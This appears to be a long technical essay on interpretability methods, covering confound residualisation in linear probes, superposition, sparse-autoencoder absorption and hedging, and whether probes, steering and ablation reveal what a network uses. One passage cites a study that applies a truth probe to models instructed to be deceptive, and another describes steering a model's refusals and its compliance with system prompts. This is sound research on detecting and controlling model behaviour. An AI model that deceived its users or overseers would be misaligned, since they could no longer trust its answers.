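Residualising the whole dataset once before cross-validation can distort the probe's test results, because the residuals then have exactly zero covariance with the nuisance over the whole dataset. If the covariance happens to be slightly positive in the training part, it must be negative in the test part.

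In the extreme case where the activations are pure noise and the target is identical to the nuisance, any chance association the probe learns in the training part has the opposite sign in the test part, so the probe does worse than chance. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte described this bias in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (2019). They predicted gender from brain scans while adjusting for brain size, and the bias disappeared when they fitted the adjustment separately within each fold.

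The molecule study avoids the problem by estimating the regression on the training molecules and applying it to both parts. Residualising the whole dataset together lowered the scores by 0.04 on average but didn't change the ranking of the models. The reversal of signs is a more likely cause of this drop than the study's explanation, that the global version removes a wider subspace, because both versions remove a regression on the same six numbers. For an unpenalised probe on 128 independent coordinates, a rough calculation gives a drop of about 0.06, which the ridge penalty would reduce.

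### Errors in the nuisance labels

Adjusting for an inaccurate label removes only part of the correlated concept's contribution. Suppose the two ±1 labels have a correlation of 0.6 and 10% of the sentiment labels are wrong at random. Regressing the activations on truth and the noisy sentiment label then gives v₁ + 0.28v₂ as the direction for truth. Without any adjustment the direction would be v₁ + 0.6v₂, so the adjustment leaves almost half of the contamination. A larger dataset with the same error rate would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce the contamination.

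This is a serious limitation for concepts such as sentiment or deception, on which annotators often disagree. A small, carefully labeled sample may be more useful than a large, automatically labeled one, especially if the small sample includes many examples where only one of the two concepts is present.

### Nuisance information that the adjustment adds

Subtracting a regression on known labels can add information about the nuisance concept to the activations. Suppose a sparse autoencoder latent is zero on most sentences and is unrelated to sentiment, but by chance its slope on the sentiment label is 0.01. After the subtraction, the zeros become −0.01 for positive sentences and +0.01 for negative ones. A linear probe finds no correlation with sentiment, but a decision tree can predict the sentiment of most sentences from the latent's sign. If truth agrees with sentiment in 80% of sentences,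 the tree can also predict truth fairly well from a latent that was originally unrelated to either.

Hamdan and colleagues call this confound leakage, and found that it can turn a null result into near-perfect prediction. EleutherAI gives a similar warning about edits that use each example's true label, and recommends ordinary LEACE for anyone who plans to train a deep network on the edited activations. LEACE applies the same fixed function to every activation, so it can't add information.

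The molecule study found a failure of this kind. Average atomic mass depends only on composition, so the residualised activations should not predict it. Ridge probes had an R² of about zero, but gradient-boosted trees reached 0.68 to 0.95. The study attributes this to nonlinear traces of composition that the linear regression left behind. The subtraction could also have leaked composition into the residuals, because it used each molecule's composition. Shuffling the activations among the molecules before residualising would help separate the two explanations, because any composition the trees then recovered must have come from the subtraction.

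## What do nonlinear and distributed representations do to the argument?

The gradient-boosted trees in the molecule study may have succeeded because the linear regression left nonlinear information about composition in the activations. Linear residualising can leave much of this information in place, because one feature can completely determine another without having any linear correlation with it.

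### Dependence without correlation

Let x₁ be standard normal and let x₂ = x₁² − 1. Their covariance is E[x₁³] − E[x₁], and both terms are zero because the distribution of x₁ is symmetric about zero. Residualising x₂ on x₁ therefore leaves x₂ unchanged, and the variance inflation factor is 1, even though x₁ determines x₂ exactly.

If y = x₂ + noise, a linear probe on both features gives x₁ a weight of 0 and x₂ a weight of 1. These are the correct partial coefficients, but they don't mean that x₂ contains information x₁ lacks. A nonlinear probe could predict y just as well from x₁ alone.

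The exclusive-or of two concepts behaves similarly. Bürger and colleagues' direction t_P encodes the product of truth and polarity, which is +1 for true affirmative and false negated statements and −1 for the rest. In a balanced dataset, this product is uncorrelated with truth, polarity or any weighted sum of the two, even though together they determine it. Residualising the activations on truth and polarity would therefore leave the product fully readable.

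A network could store two unrelated concepts along one direction. Suppose the projection s onto that direction is −2, −1, 1 or 2, equally often. Its sign shows whether a text has positive sentiment, and its size shows whether the text is a question. The question label has no covariance with s, so a least-squares or logistic probe gives s a weight of 0. LEACE, which removes only covariance with the label, would leave s unchanged. But a probe that also has s² as a feature can identify every question, because s² is 1 for one kind of text and 4 for the other.

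### Subtracting curves instead of lines

If a nuisance variable z affects a feature x nonlinearly, we can residualise with a more flexible prediction. The usual starting point is the partially linear model, which *Model Averaging and Double Machine Learning* (2024) describes as a natural extension of linear regression:

y = θx + g(z) + u

Here g can be any function, and the noise u averages zero whatever x and z are. If we average both sides over all examples with the same z and subtract the result, g(z) drops out:

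y − E[y|z] = θ(x − E[x|z]) + u

So we predict x and y from z as flexibly as necessary, keep both residuals, and regress one on the other.

For example, let z be standardised sentence length and let x = z² − 1 + v, where v is independent noise with variance 2. This feature is high for very short and very long sentences. Let y = z² − 1 + u, so that y depends on length in the same way but has no other connection to x. The correct θ is 0, but the slope we get depends on what we subtract:

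| Subtracted from x | Subtracted from y | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear prediction | Best linear prediction | 0.50 |
| 90% of the curve | Nothing | 0.10 |
| 90% of the curve | 90% of the curve | 0.01 |
| The whole curve | The whole curve | 0 |

In the ordinary theorem, residualising y is optional. Here it matters because we have to estimate the curves. If our predictions miss a part a(z) of the curve in x and a part b(z) of the curve in y, the error in the slope is

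(E[ab] − θE[a²]) / (Var(v) + E[a²])

Each term in the numerator multiplies two errors, so two errors of 10% have an effect of about 1%. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) calls this insensitivity to small errors Neyman orthogonality. If we don't residualise y, b is the whole curve and the effect is ten times as large.

*Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (2016) combines residualisation with cross-fitting, in which we train the flexible predictors on one part of the data and compute residuals on another. Without cross-fitting, a sufficiently flexible predictor could fit the noise in its training data, and the residuals would shrink towards zero.

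Alleman, Mamou and colleagues (2021), in *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure*, used a partially linear model to study BERT. They swapped two adjacent words in a sentence and measured how far the sentence's representation moved. Swaps across a phrase boundary moved it further than swaps within one phrase. But words in the same phrase also co-occur more often in general, which could explain the difference.

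They therefore adjusted for co-occurrence with ten cubic splines, which are smooth curves made of joined cubic pieces. The splines add ten predictors to a least-squares regression, so the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem still applies exactly. In the last layer, the adjustment reduced the size of the coefficient from 0.042 to 0.031, so co-occurrence explained only about a quarter of it. In the first layer, the coefficient was already tiny, and it was no longer significant after the adjustment. These coefficients concern distances between representations, not probe weights, but one could adjust a probe's features for sentence length or text probability in the same way.

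The method still assumes that θ is the same for every z. If the effect of x varies with z, the slope is an average of the different effects, with more weight on values of z where x varies more. *Model Averaging and Double Machine Learning* describes this as an advantage over linear regression, whose coefficients need not be positively weighted averages. But the average can be 0 even when x has an effect at every value of z. If y = zx, as in an exclusive-or, and z is +1 or −1 equally often with x varying equally in both cases, the two effects are +1 and −1, so the method would find no effect.

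It also requires x to vary when z is fixed. If we adjust x₂ = x₁² − 1 for x₁, the flexible residual is zero and there is no slope to estimate. This is correct, because x₂ contains no information beyond x₁. The same could easily happen if we adjusted one coordinate of an activation for the other 4,095, since a flexible prediction from so many coordinates would leave a smaller residual than a linear one does. The method is therefore better suited to adjusting for a few measured nuisance variables.

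### Three directions in a plane

Superposition causes a different problem, which flexible predictions can't solve. A layer with superposition stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap. A small example has three features in a plane, along directions of length 1 at 120° to one another:

a₁ = (1, 0)

a₂ = (−½, √3/2)

a₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Suppose a probe uses three readings, the projections of the activation onto these directions. The directions sum to zero, so the readings do too. Each reading is therefore minus the sum of the other two, so regressing it on them leaves a residual of zero, and the theorem's formula gives 0/0. We can add the same number to all three weights without changing any score, so the weights (1, 0, 0), (0, −1, −1) and (⅔, −⅓, −⅓) all describe the same probe. With a very small ridge penalty, the fitted weights would be approximately the last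 of these, which is the shortest.

In d dimensions, any d linearly independent readings determine every other linear reading. If the other readings include d such readings, the residual of the one we care about is zero. Having fewer examples than coordinates also makes the residuals zero, but more data fixes that, whereas here the weights would remain undetermined even with infinite data. The data can still determine the probe's direction in activation space, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃, which is a₁ for all three sets of weights above.

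However, that direction depends heavily on which features occur in the training data. If the three features vary independently and equally, the least-squares probe for feature 1 points along a₁. If feature 3 never occurs in training, the probe can cancel feature 2 by turning 30° away from a₁, which makes it orthogonal to a₂. When feature 3 appears later, each unit of it lowers the score by as much as a unit of feature 1 raises it. Preventing this would have required training examples of feature 3. Balancing the labels of features 1 and 2 would not have helped, because they were already uncorrelated.

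### Linear representation and linear accessibility

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that people often treat as one. Linear representation means that an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. Linear accessibility means that every feature has a probe vector b whose dot product with the activation is within a tolerance ε of the feature's value.

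The three-direction example has linear representation by construction, but its linear accessibility is poor. For any probe vector b, the products b·a₁, b·a₂ and b·a₃ sum to zero. A probe for feature 1 would ideally have products of 1, 0 and 0, but the closest it can get is ⅔, −⅓ and −⅓. Its error is therefore at least ⅓, however much data we have. If only one feature is active at a time, always with the value 1, a nonlinear rule that picks the largest reading makes no errors.

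Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a layer needs to store m features when at most k of them are active at once. Up to constant factors that depend on the tolerance, the answers are:

| Decoder | Dimensions that suffice | Dimensions required |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | k log(m/k) | |
| Linear | k² log m | k² log(m/k) / log k |

The nonlinear result comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, but the linear bounds are new. To show that k² log m dimensions suffice, Garg and colleagues represent features with random directions and use each direction as its own probe. If any two directions overlap by less than ε/k, then k active features together change a probe's output by less than ε. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to grow as k²/ε². The log m factor is there because every pair of directions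 must meet the overlap bound.

The lower bound holds for any choice of directions and probes, except at very small tolerances. For features that are either on or off, a similar bound holds even if each probe adds a constant and applies an increasing activation function. So linear probes can work with exponentially many stored features, but they do much worse than nonlinear decoders when many features are active at once.

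These linear bounds cover the worst case, in which the interfering features may all push a reading in the same direction. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that about k log m dimensions are enough, with high probability, for a fixed set of active features when the directions are random. For 16,384 features, 20 active at once, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's formula gives about 2,400 dimensions if there is no noise, compared with about 77,000 for the random construction behind the worst-case guarantee. Both numbers are sufficient rather than necessary, but they suggest that a layer with 4,096 dimensions could support accurate linear probes on typical inputs and still fail on some combinations of active features.

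The failures might not be random. Vompa notes that features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions, which helps a decoder when both are present. The same overlap could hurt the decoder on an unusual combination such as "Christmas in July".

Garg and colleagues' representation and probe vectors correspond to the patterns and filters in the earlier section. For a probe to work, its vector must be nearly orthogonal to the other features' representation vectors, but it need not be nearly orthogonal to their probe vectors. In one of their constructions, each feature starts with its own direction, nearly orthogonal to the others. They then add the same long vector to every representation vector and a different long vector to every probe vector. If both added vectors are three times as long as the originals, the representation vectors of any two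 features have a cosine of about 0.9, while each feature's own representation and probe vectors have a cosine of only about 0.1. With enough dimensions, the probes still recover every feature accurately.

A high cosine between two concept directions therefore doesn't prove that their probes interfere. But this construction needs long vectors. Garg and colleagues prove that if all the vectors have length close to 1 and the tolerance is small, each feature's two vectors nearly coincide and the vectors of different features are nearly orthogonal.

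### Coordinates and rotations

Suppose a concept moves four coordinates equally, so that the best probe has a weight of ½ on each. We can rotate the activation space so that the same probe has weights of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The probe's scores stay the same, but the concept now appears to sit in a single coordinate. Unless something distinguishes one set of coordinates from the others, the weight on a single coordinate has no meaning of its own.

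Variance inflation factors also depend on the choice of coordinates. In the running example, x₁ and x₂ both have a factor of 5.26, but rotating them by 45° gives their scaled sum and difference, which both have a factor of 1. The rotation doesn't change the total variance of the weights, so it is better to study the instability of the whole weight vector than the factors of individual coordinates.

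Ridge regression makes the same predictions before and after a rotation, provided we don't standardise, because rotating a vector doesn't change its length. The lasso doesn't, because a rotation can change the sum of the absolute weights. In the four-coordinate example, that sum falls from 2 to 1, so the lasso penalty on the probe is smaller in the rotated coordinates.

The network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so individual neurons are more likely to be meaningful than individual coordinates of the residual stream, the running sum to which a language model's layers add their outputs. The layers of LLaMA3-8B read this stream through matrices, so one could rotate the stream and adjust the matrices to match without changing the model's outputs. Cavus and colleagues' search for hallucination neurons is therefore more reasonable than a search for hallucination coordinates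 in the residual stream would be.

Some concepts don't have a single direction in any coordinate system. Garg and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues, who argue that some features of language models need more than one dimension. For example, if a network arranged the days of the week evenly around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0), a least-squares probe for any one day would point from the centre towards that day. Across the seven probes, the weight on the first coordinate would range from −0.26 to 0.29. Rotating the circle within its plane would change all of these weights but not the plane itself.

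Treating both coordinates as a block makes more sense here. The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem lets us residualise the two together on everything else and measure how much the pair adds to the prediction. Removing only one direction can be misleading. If we erase the Monday label with LEACE, the first coordinate disappears. In the second coordinate, Monday is at 0, with three days above it and three below. A linear probe for Monday now gets a weight of 0, but a nonlinear one can still identify Monday perfectly.

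### Absorption

Sparse autoencoder latents can avoid the exact collinearity of superposed readings because they are nonlinear functions of the activation. In the three-direction example, suppose at most one feature is active at a time, with the value 1. When feature 1 is active, the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. If we replace negative readings with zero, they become 1, 0 and 0. The latents then match the features exactly, so they are only as correlated as the features. With enough examples, we can estimate a weight for each latent even if there are more latents than dimensions.

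But correlation between features also affects what the latents learn. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents for the first letter of a word and found an effect they call absorption. In a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, one latent was active on most words starting with S but not on "short". Instead, a latent specific to "short" was active, and its direction included some of the "starts with S" direction.

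The sparsity penalty explains this. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, so an autoencoder with a separate latent for each feature would need two active latents. It can reconstruct the activation equally well with one by adding the S direction to the "short" latent.

Absorption changes the weights of a probe. Suppose 25% of words start with S and 5% are "short", as in the firing rates of Chanin and colleagues' toy model. Let each latent be 1 when active and 0 otherwise, and train a least-squares probe for "starts with S" on both:

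| Latents | Correlation between latents | Weight on S latent | Weight on "short" latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| After absorption | −0.11 | 1 | 1 |

Both sets of weights are correct partial coefficients, and both probes are perfect. But after absorption, the "short" latent gets as much weight as the general S latent, because the S latent misses every occurrence of "short". Absorption also makes the latents less correlated, so a low variance inflation factor doesn't show that they match the concepts in their labels. Someone who residualised other features on the S latent would fail to adjust for the first letter of "short".

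Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders. They consider their measure conservative because it counts only cases where the main latent is completely inactive and a single other latent has replaced it. *SAEBench* (2025) extended the measure to partial absorption and to cases where several latents share the absorbed feature.

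*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) suggests on theoretical grounds that absorption is a natural result of the training objective. It argues that a general feature and a more specific one can't remain separate in an optimal sparse dictionary unless their directions coincide. Absorption makes the two latents mutually exclusive, which is stable.

It is harder to predict how much absorption a real model will have. Before testing 50 families of related words in Pythia-160m, *HiPACE* (2026) set a criterion of a rank correlation of −0.6 or lower between a theoretical quantity and a measure of absorption. The correlation was +0.41, and a replication also failed to meet the criterion.

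### Hedging

Absorption happens when the autoencoder has a latent for each feature. If it has too few latents, it may mix part of a feature that lacks its own latent into the latent for a correlated feature. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this hedging. They trained autoencoders with a single latent on two features with orthogonal directions, f₁ and f₂. The latent mainly represented f₁, and the component of f₂ mixed into it depended on how the two features occurred together.

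The omitted-variable formula explains the pattern. Suppose the latent is active exactly when f₁ is. The direction that best reconstructs the activations is then the difference of means between examples with and without f₁, which is f₁ plus a multiple of f₂. The multiple is the probability of f₂ when f₁ is present minus its probability when f₁ is absent:

| Relation of f₂ to f₁ | Predicted multiple of f₂ | Result in the experiment |
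|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 | No f₂ |
| Occurs only with f₁ | 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 | About a quarter as much f₂ as f₁ |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | Some f₂, unless the sparsity penalty is high |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 | A negative amount of f₂ |

The quarter is slightly more than the formula predicts, probably because the trained latent doesn't activate exactly as we assumed. With a second latent, the autoencoder learned both correlated features correctly, but absorption would occur if one feature occurred only with the other.

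To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained autoencoders and continued training. If an old latent had included part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should change along the new one's. They compared this change with the change along random directions. Hedging was much worse in narrow autoencoders, but some remained even with 65,536 latents. In one case, a single added latent came to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along its direction represented the "rel" attribute, which mainly occurs in such links.

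Making an autoencoder wider therefore reduces hedging but tends to increase absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders also train nested subsets of the latents to reconstruct activations on their own. They have less absorption but more hedging, because the smallest subsets are effectively narrow autoencoders. Chanin and colleagues improved several benchmark scores by giving the smaller subsets less weight in the training loss, but they expect that no single setting can remove both problems for every feature.

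The number of active latents also affects whether an autoencoder recovers correlated features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, generated data from 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder with 11 active latents recovered the features, but one with only 5 mixed correlated features together. At that limit of 5, the incorrect latents had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true features, so training to reduce reconstruction error favored the incorrect latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used autoencoders have too few active latents.

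### Newer evidence on whether latents can be trusted

In larger simulations, good reconstruction also doesn't reliably show that an autoencoder has recovered the true features. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), stronger correlation between features increased the share of variance that autoencoders explained but slightly reduced how well their latents detected the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) generated activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Three types of autoencoder explained 67–73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A fourth type, TopK, recovered nearly all of them in one of the two versions of the data.

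That is an unusually hard test. Vompa's formula requires about 2,100 dimensions for these numbers of features at the same tolerance and failure rate. The formula is relevant because an ordinary sparse autoencoder's encoder is a linear reading followed by a threshold, so it has much the same difficulties as a linear probe. Vompa proposes an encoder that refines its estimate over several steps, each using what the previous estimate failed to reconstruct.

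Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) report the most encouraging results in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features found with roughly 4,000 latents also appeared in every larger autoencoder. In three hierarchies (word prefixes, places and species), the two largest sizes best recovered both general and specific features. Some general features disappeared as the autoencoders grew, then returned at larger sizes.

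This conflicts with the view that wider autoencoders inevitably lose general features. Sparsity may explain the difference, since Peng and colleagues' theory requires an appropriate number of active latents, and too few can cause both absorption and mixing. The choice of models may also explain it, since the features of a whole text could be easier to separate than those of a single token. Repeating the experiment on the activations people usually probe would be useful.

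Even in Peng and colleagues' theory, no autoencoder can separate two features that always occur together in its training data. Adding texts that contain one feature without the other would help, but adding more latents would not.

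## Does a partial coefficient show what the network uses?

A sparse autoencoder latent can match a concept exactly and have a precisely estimated weight in a probe, yet have no effect on the network's output. The weight shows whether the latent helps predict the label once the other features are included, but not whether the concept changes the activation or whether the output depends on that change.

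A version of the heartbeat example separates these three questions. Let one coordinate respond to truth and sentence length, h₁ = t + l, and another only to length, h₂ = l. The probe's weights for truth, the filter, are (1, −1), and truth moves the activation along the pattern, (1, 0). The later layers have weights of their own, which play no part in training the probe. If the output is a weighted sum u·h, adding a vector v to the activation changes the output by u·v:

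| Output weights u | Effect of truth on the output | Effect of adding the pattern | Effect of adding the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The probe is the same in all three rows. In the second row, the network uses truth, but adding the filter doesn't change the output. In the third, the network doesn't use truth, but adding the filter changes the output because it lowers the coordinate that tracks length. In all three rows, adding the pattern correctly shows whether the network uses truth, but only because truth and length are uncorrelated here, so the pattern doesn't mix them.

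### When holding a feature fixed misleads

A partial coefficient is sometimes further from the causal effect than a marginal one, even though adjusting for the other features can make it look closer.

Suppose x₁ is a feature in an early layer with variance 1, x₂ = 0.8x₁ + noise is a feature in a later layer, and the output is y = x₂ + noise. Raising x₁ by 1 raises y by 0.8, which is also the marginal coefficient of x₁. In a regression on both features, x₁ gets a weight of 0 and x₂ a weight of 1. Because x₁ affects y only through x₂, adjusting for x₂ removes the effect we wanted to measure. Coordinates of the same layer at the same token don't affect one another, so this problem mainly affects probes that combine layers, such as those of Cavus and colleagues, which pool neurons from all of Gemma 3 4B.

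Suppressors get their weight because adjusting for a common effect of two unrelated variables creates an association between them. Let truth t, length l and noise e be uncorrelated, each with variance 1, and let x₁ = t + l + e and x₂ = l. In a regression predicting t, the coefficient of x₂ is 0 when x₂ is the only feature and −0.5 when x₁ is included. Among sentences with the same value of x₁, the longer ones are less likely to be true, because length accounts for more of that value.

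Features in one regression can have different causal roles, so their coefficients may not be comparable. Westreich and Greenland (2013) give a medical example in *The Table 2 Fallacy*. Suppose age affects smoking, both affect the risk of HIV infection, and all three affect the risk of stroke. In a regression of stroke on all three, the coefficient on HIV gives its total effect, but the coefficient on smoking leaves out any effect through HIV, and the coefficient on age leaves out any effects through smoking and HIV.

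If an unmeasured factor also affects both smoking and stroke, the HIV coefficient is still correct, but the smoking and age coefficients are biased. The smoking coefficient includes some of the unmeasured factor's effect. The age coefficient is biased because the regression adjusts for smoking, which both age and the unmeasured factor affect.

*Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* points out that a single regression applies the same adjustments to every variable, even when the variables need different ones. Westreich and Greenland suggest fitting a separate model for each total effect. Doing this for a probe on thousands of features would require knowing how the features affect one another, which is usually what the researcher is trying to find out.

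### Combining encoding and decoding results

Marginal and partial associations together can support some causal conclusions that neither supports alone. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) identifies these conclusions. The rules depend on whether the label comes before or after the measured activity. For example, the truth of a sentence that a model reads comes before the activation, while whether the model then refuses a request comes after it.

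| Associated with the label by itself | Helps prediction given the other features | If the label comes first | If the activation comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An effect of the concept | Possibly a cause of the response |
| Yes | No | An indirect effect, through other measured features | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but provides context | Not a cause, but provides context |
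| No | No | Neither | Neither |

A feature "provides context" if it helps us interpret another feature, as length does above. Weichwald and colleagues prefer this term to "confound" because such a feature can be informative about causal structure.

They tried the rules on brain recordings from 18 people who were told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. Some rhythms in higher areas of the cortex were associated with the instruction but did not improve predictions of it, so they concluded that the instruction affected those rhythms only through other brain activity.

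The conclusions for labels that come first hold only if the experimenter assigns the label at random. Most truth datasets don't meet this condition, since true and false sentences may also differ in sentiment or how likely their text is. The rules also assume that every statistical independence in the data comes from the causal structure, rather than from a coincidence such as two effects cancelling out.

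This second assumption is doubtful for activations. In the earlier example with three directions in a plane, any two readings determine the third, so no reading adds information to the other two. The rules would classify all three as indirect effects, each acting through the others, which can't be right.

Even when the assumptions hold, the strongest positive conclusion is that a feature may be a cause of a response, because some unmeasured part of the network could be driving both. With a language model, though, we can edit the activation and see whether the response changes.

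### Steering along a direction

Steering means adding a multiple of some vector to the activations while the model writes. *How Language Models Choose Sides* steered Llama-3.1-8B in four kinds of conflict between the system prompt and the user, such as a request for JSON against a request for plain text. Each setting produced 768 responses. These are the shares of coherent responses that followed the system prompt:

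| Direction | Followed the system prompt |
|---|---|
| No steering | 13% |
| Difference of means corrected for correlated coordinates | 16% |
| Logistic probe for one kind of conflict, strength 5 | 11–26% |
| Mean of the four logistic probes, strength 5 | 40% |
| Mean of the four logistic probes, strength 7 | 53% |

The corrected difference of means separated the two outcomes best at this layer, but it barely changed the model's behaviour. Probe weights can still steer the model, since the most successful direction was an average of them. Averaging may have cancelled sampling noise, or parts of each probe specific to one kind of conflict. *How Language Models Choose Sides* doesn't include the pattern, the plain difference of means, in this comparison, so we can't tell whether the pattern would have steered the model even better.

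Counting only coherent responses matters because, with one probe direction, the model appeared to follow the system prompt 28% of the time even though 98% of its responses were repetition loops.

A difference of means can fail too. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the small model Gemma 2-2B about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The difference of means separated the two kinds of question perfectly. Adding it to the activations should have made the model refuse more questions about invented things, but the model refused fewer.

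They had more success with a vector taken from the model's output weights, which favours words that open cautious answers. They rotated this vector by 15° towards one that favours refusals. On new questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions, and the model wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions. It isn't clear how much the rotation contributed. In an earlier test on 20 invented things, the unrotated vector produced 17 refusals and the rotated one 18, and they didn't test the unrotated vector on the new questions.

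Galeone and colleagues found a single vector that both predicts and controls whether a model wraps its JSON in a code block. The vector is the difference between the output weights for an opening brace and those for a code-block marker. Adding it stopped the wrapping every time, while none of 100 random directions did. But a direction computed from activations with and without the wrapping was nearly orthogonal to this vector, so a researcher who started from the activations would have found a different one.

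Correctness seems especially hard to steer. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a model with 3 million parameters on a puzzle about combining six numbers to reach a target. By the end of the model's written reasoning, linear probes predicted whether its answer would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.94. On 256 new problems, steering with the probe weights at all 22 attention heads corrected 3 wrong answers and spoiled 7 right ones. In their better settings, differences of means corrected 5 and spoiled 4, and vectors trained directly to make correct answers more likely corrected 5 and spoiled 3. These numbers are too small to rule out a slight benefit, but they are not evidence of reliable control.

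*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure for seven ways of choosing a direction, including probe weights and the difference of means, but its evaluations were small.

One likely reason is that a fixed vector can't specify the right answer to each problem. The results of Mehrafarin and Konstas fit this explanation. They rotated the last activation of the answer-only prompt towards a direction built from each question's recovering and failed activations. Accuracy rose from 46% to 85% in LLaMA and from 52% to 86% in Qwen. When they averaged these directions over all questions in a task, accuracy was only 46% and 50%. The question-specific directions come from activations that had already produced the right answer when patched in, so they may contain much of that answer rather than a general signal of correctness.

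Sparse autoencoder features give another way to compare what a probe reads with what the network uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied the truth probe of Bürger and colleagues to models instructed to be truthful or deceptive. Intervening on the features best aligned with the probe's weights flipped the model's behaviour in 6.1% of cases. Using activation statistics to help choose the features raised this to 17.6%. This may have helped partly because it combines the weights with information about how activations vary, as converting a filter into a pattern does.

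### Removing a direction

Steering shows that the output can respond to a direction, but the network might not normally rely on it. We can test whether it does by projecting the direction out of the activation and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

This test can also mislead if we remove the filter. In the first example, projecting out (1, −1) leaves both coordinates equal to l + ½t. If the output weights are (1, 1), the output is t + 2l both before and after, so the removal has no effect even though the network uses truth. If the output weights are (0, 1), the output changes from l to l + ½t, so the removal makes the output depend on truth when it didn't before.

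*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small transformers trained on sequences of brackets. Probes could read how deeply the brackets were nested, but removing the directions the probes used had almost no effect. Given the example above, this is weaker evidence than it seems that the models didn't use nesting depth. The models also tracked the most recent unclosed bracket, and the evidence that they used this information is more convincing, because blocking the one attention connection that carried it made performance collapse.

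A network can also use information that a linear probe decodes poorly. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), vision models counted the objects in an image. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the objects' positions changed the predicted count, although probes could barely decode the count there. In the final layers, probes decoded the count accurately from the same positions, but replacing those activations no longer changed the prediction.

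### Many vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that a network's behaviour can't establish whether a successful steering vector is the network's own direction for the concept. For small changes, adding a vector v to the activation changes the outputs by approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of the outputs' sensitivities to each coordinate of the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, then v plus any multiple of v₀ has the same effect as v, to this approximation.

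The algebra is correct, but it requires such a v₀ to exist. A language model has far more possible output tokens than activation coordinates, so every direction could in principle affect the output. J also changes from prompt to prompt, and the same v₀ would have to work for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the number of suitable directions from how little the activations vary across 200 prompts. But low variation along a direction doesn't make it suitable, because the output could still be very sensitive to changes in that direction.

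The experiments used five traits, such as formality and politeness, in two models. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector hardly changed the trait scores, which were measured by classifiers, with average differences of about 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations. But vectors of this kind did change the model's next-token scores, by 54% to 105% as much as the steering vector did, so they affected the network in ways that the classifiers hardly detected.

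A simpler argument supports a weaker version of the claim. If we summarise behaviour by one average score, adding a small steering vector v changes that score by g·v, where g is the score's average gradient. All vectors with the same g·v have the same effect on the score, so in a model like Llama-3.1-8B, v can vary along 4,095 dimensions without changing that effect. A random unit vector's dot product with g is typically only about 1/64 of g's length, so adding one would barely change the score even if the network responded to every direction.

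Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared differences of means with the first principal component of the activations. The cosines between these vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the resulting trait scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. Scores this close could also mean that neither vector had much effect, particularly where the two pointed in largely opposite directions.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that seven types of training prompt produced steering vectors with distinct directions for the same behaviours, but with similar overall performance across 36 datasets. A successful steering vector is therefore not unique, just as the weights of a probe with too few training examples are not unique.

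### Steering changes overlapping features

A defender could reply that interventions isolate a concept no better than probe weights do, since adding v to an activation changes the reading along every probe vector b by b·v. In the example with three directions in a plane, adding a₁ raises the first reading by 1 and lowers each of the others by ½.

To change one reading while leaving the others alone, v has to be orthogonal to all the other probe vectors. The shortest vector that does this and raises the reading along b by 1 is

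v = r / (r·r)

where r is what remains of b after we project it onto the span of the other probe vectors. This is the same residualising as in the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, applied to probe vectors instead of lists of data. It fails in the same way too. In the plane, r is zero, so no vector can change one reading without changing another.

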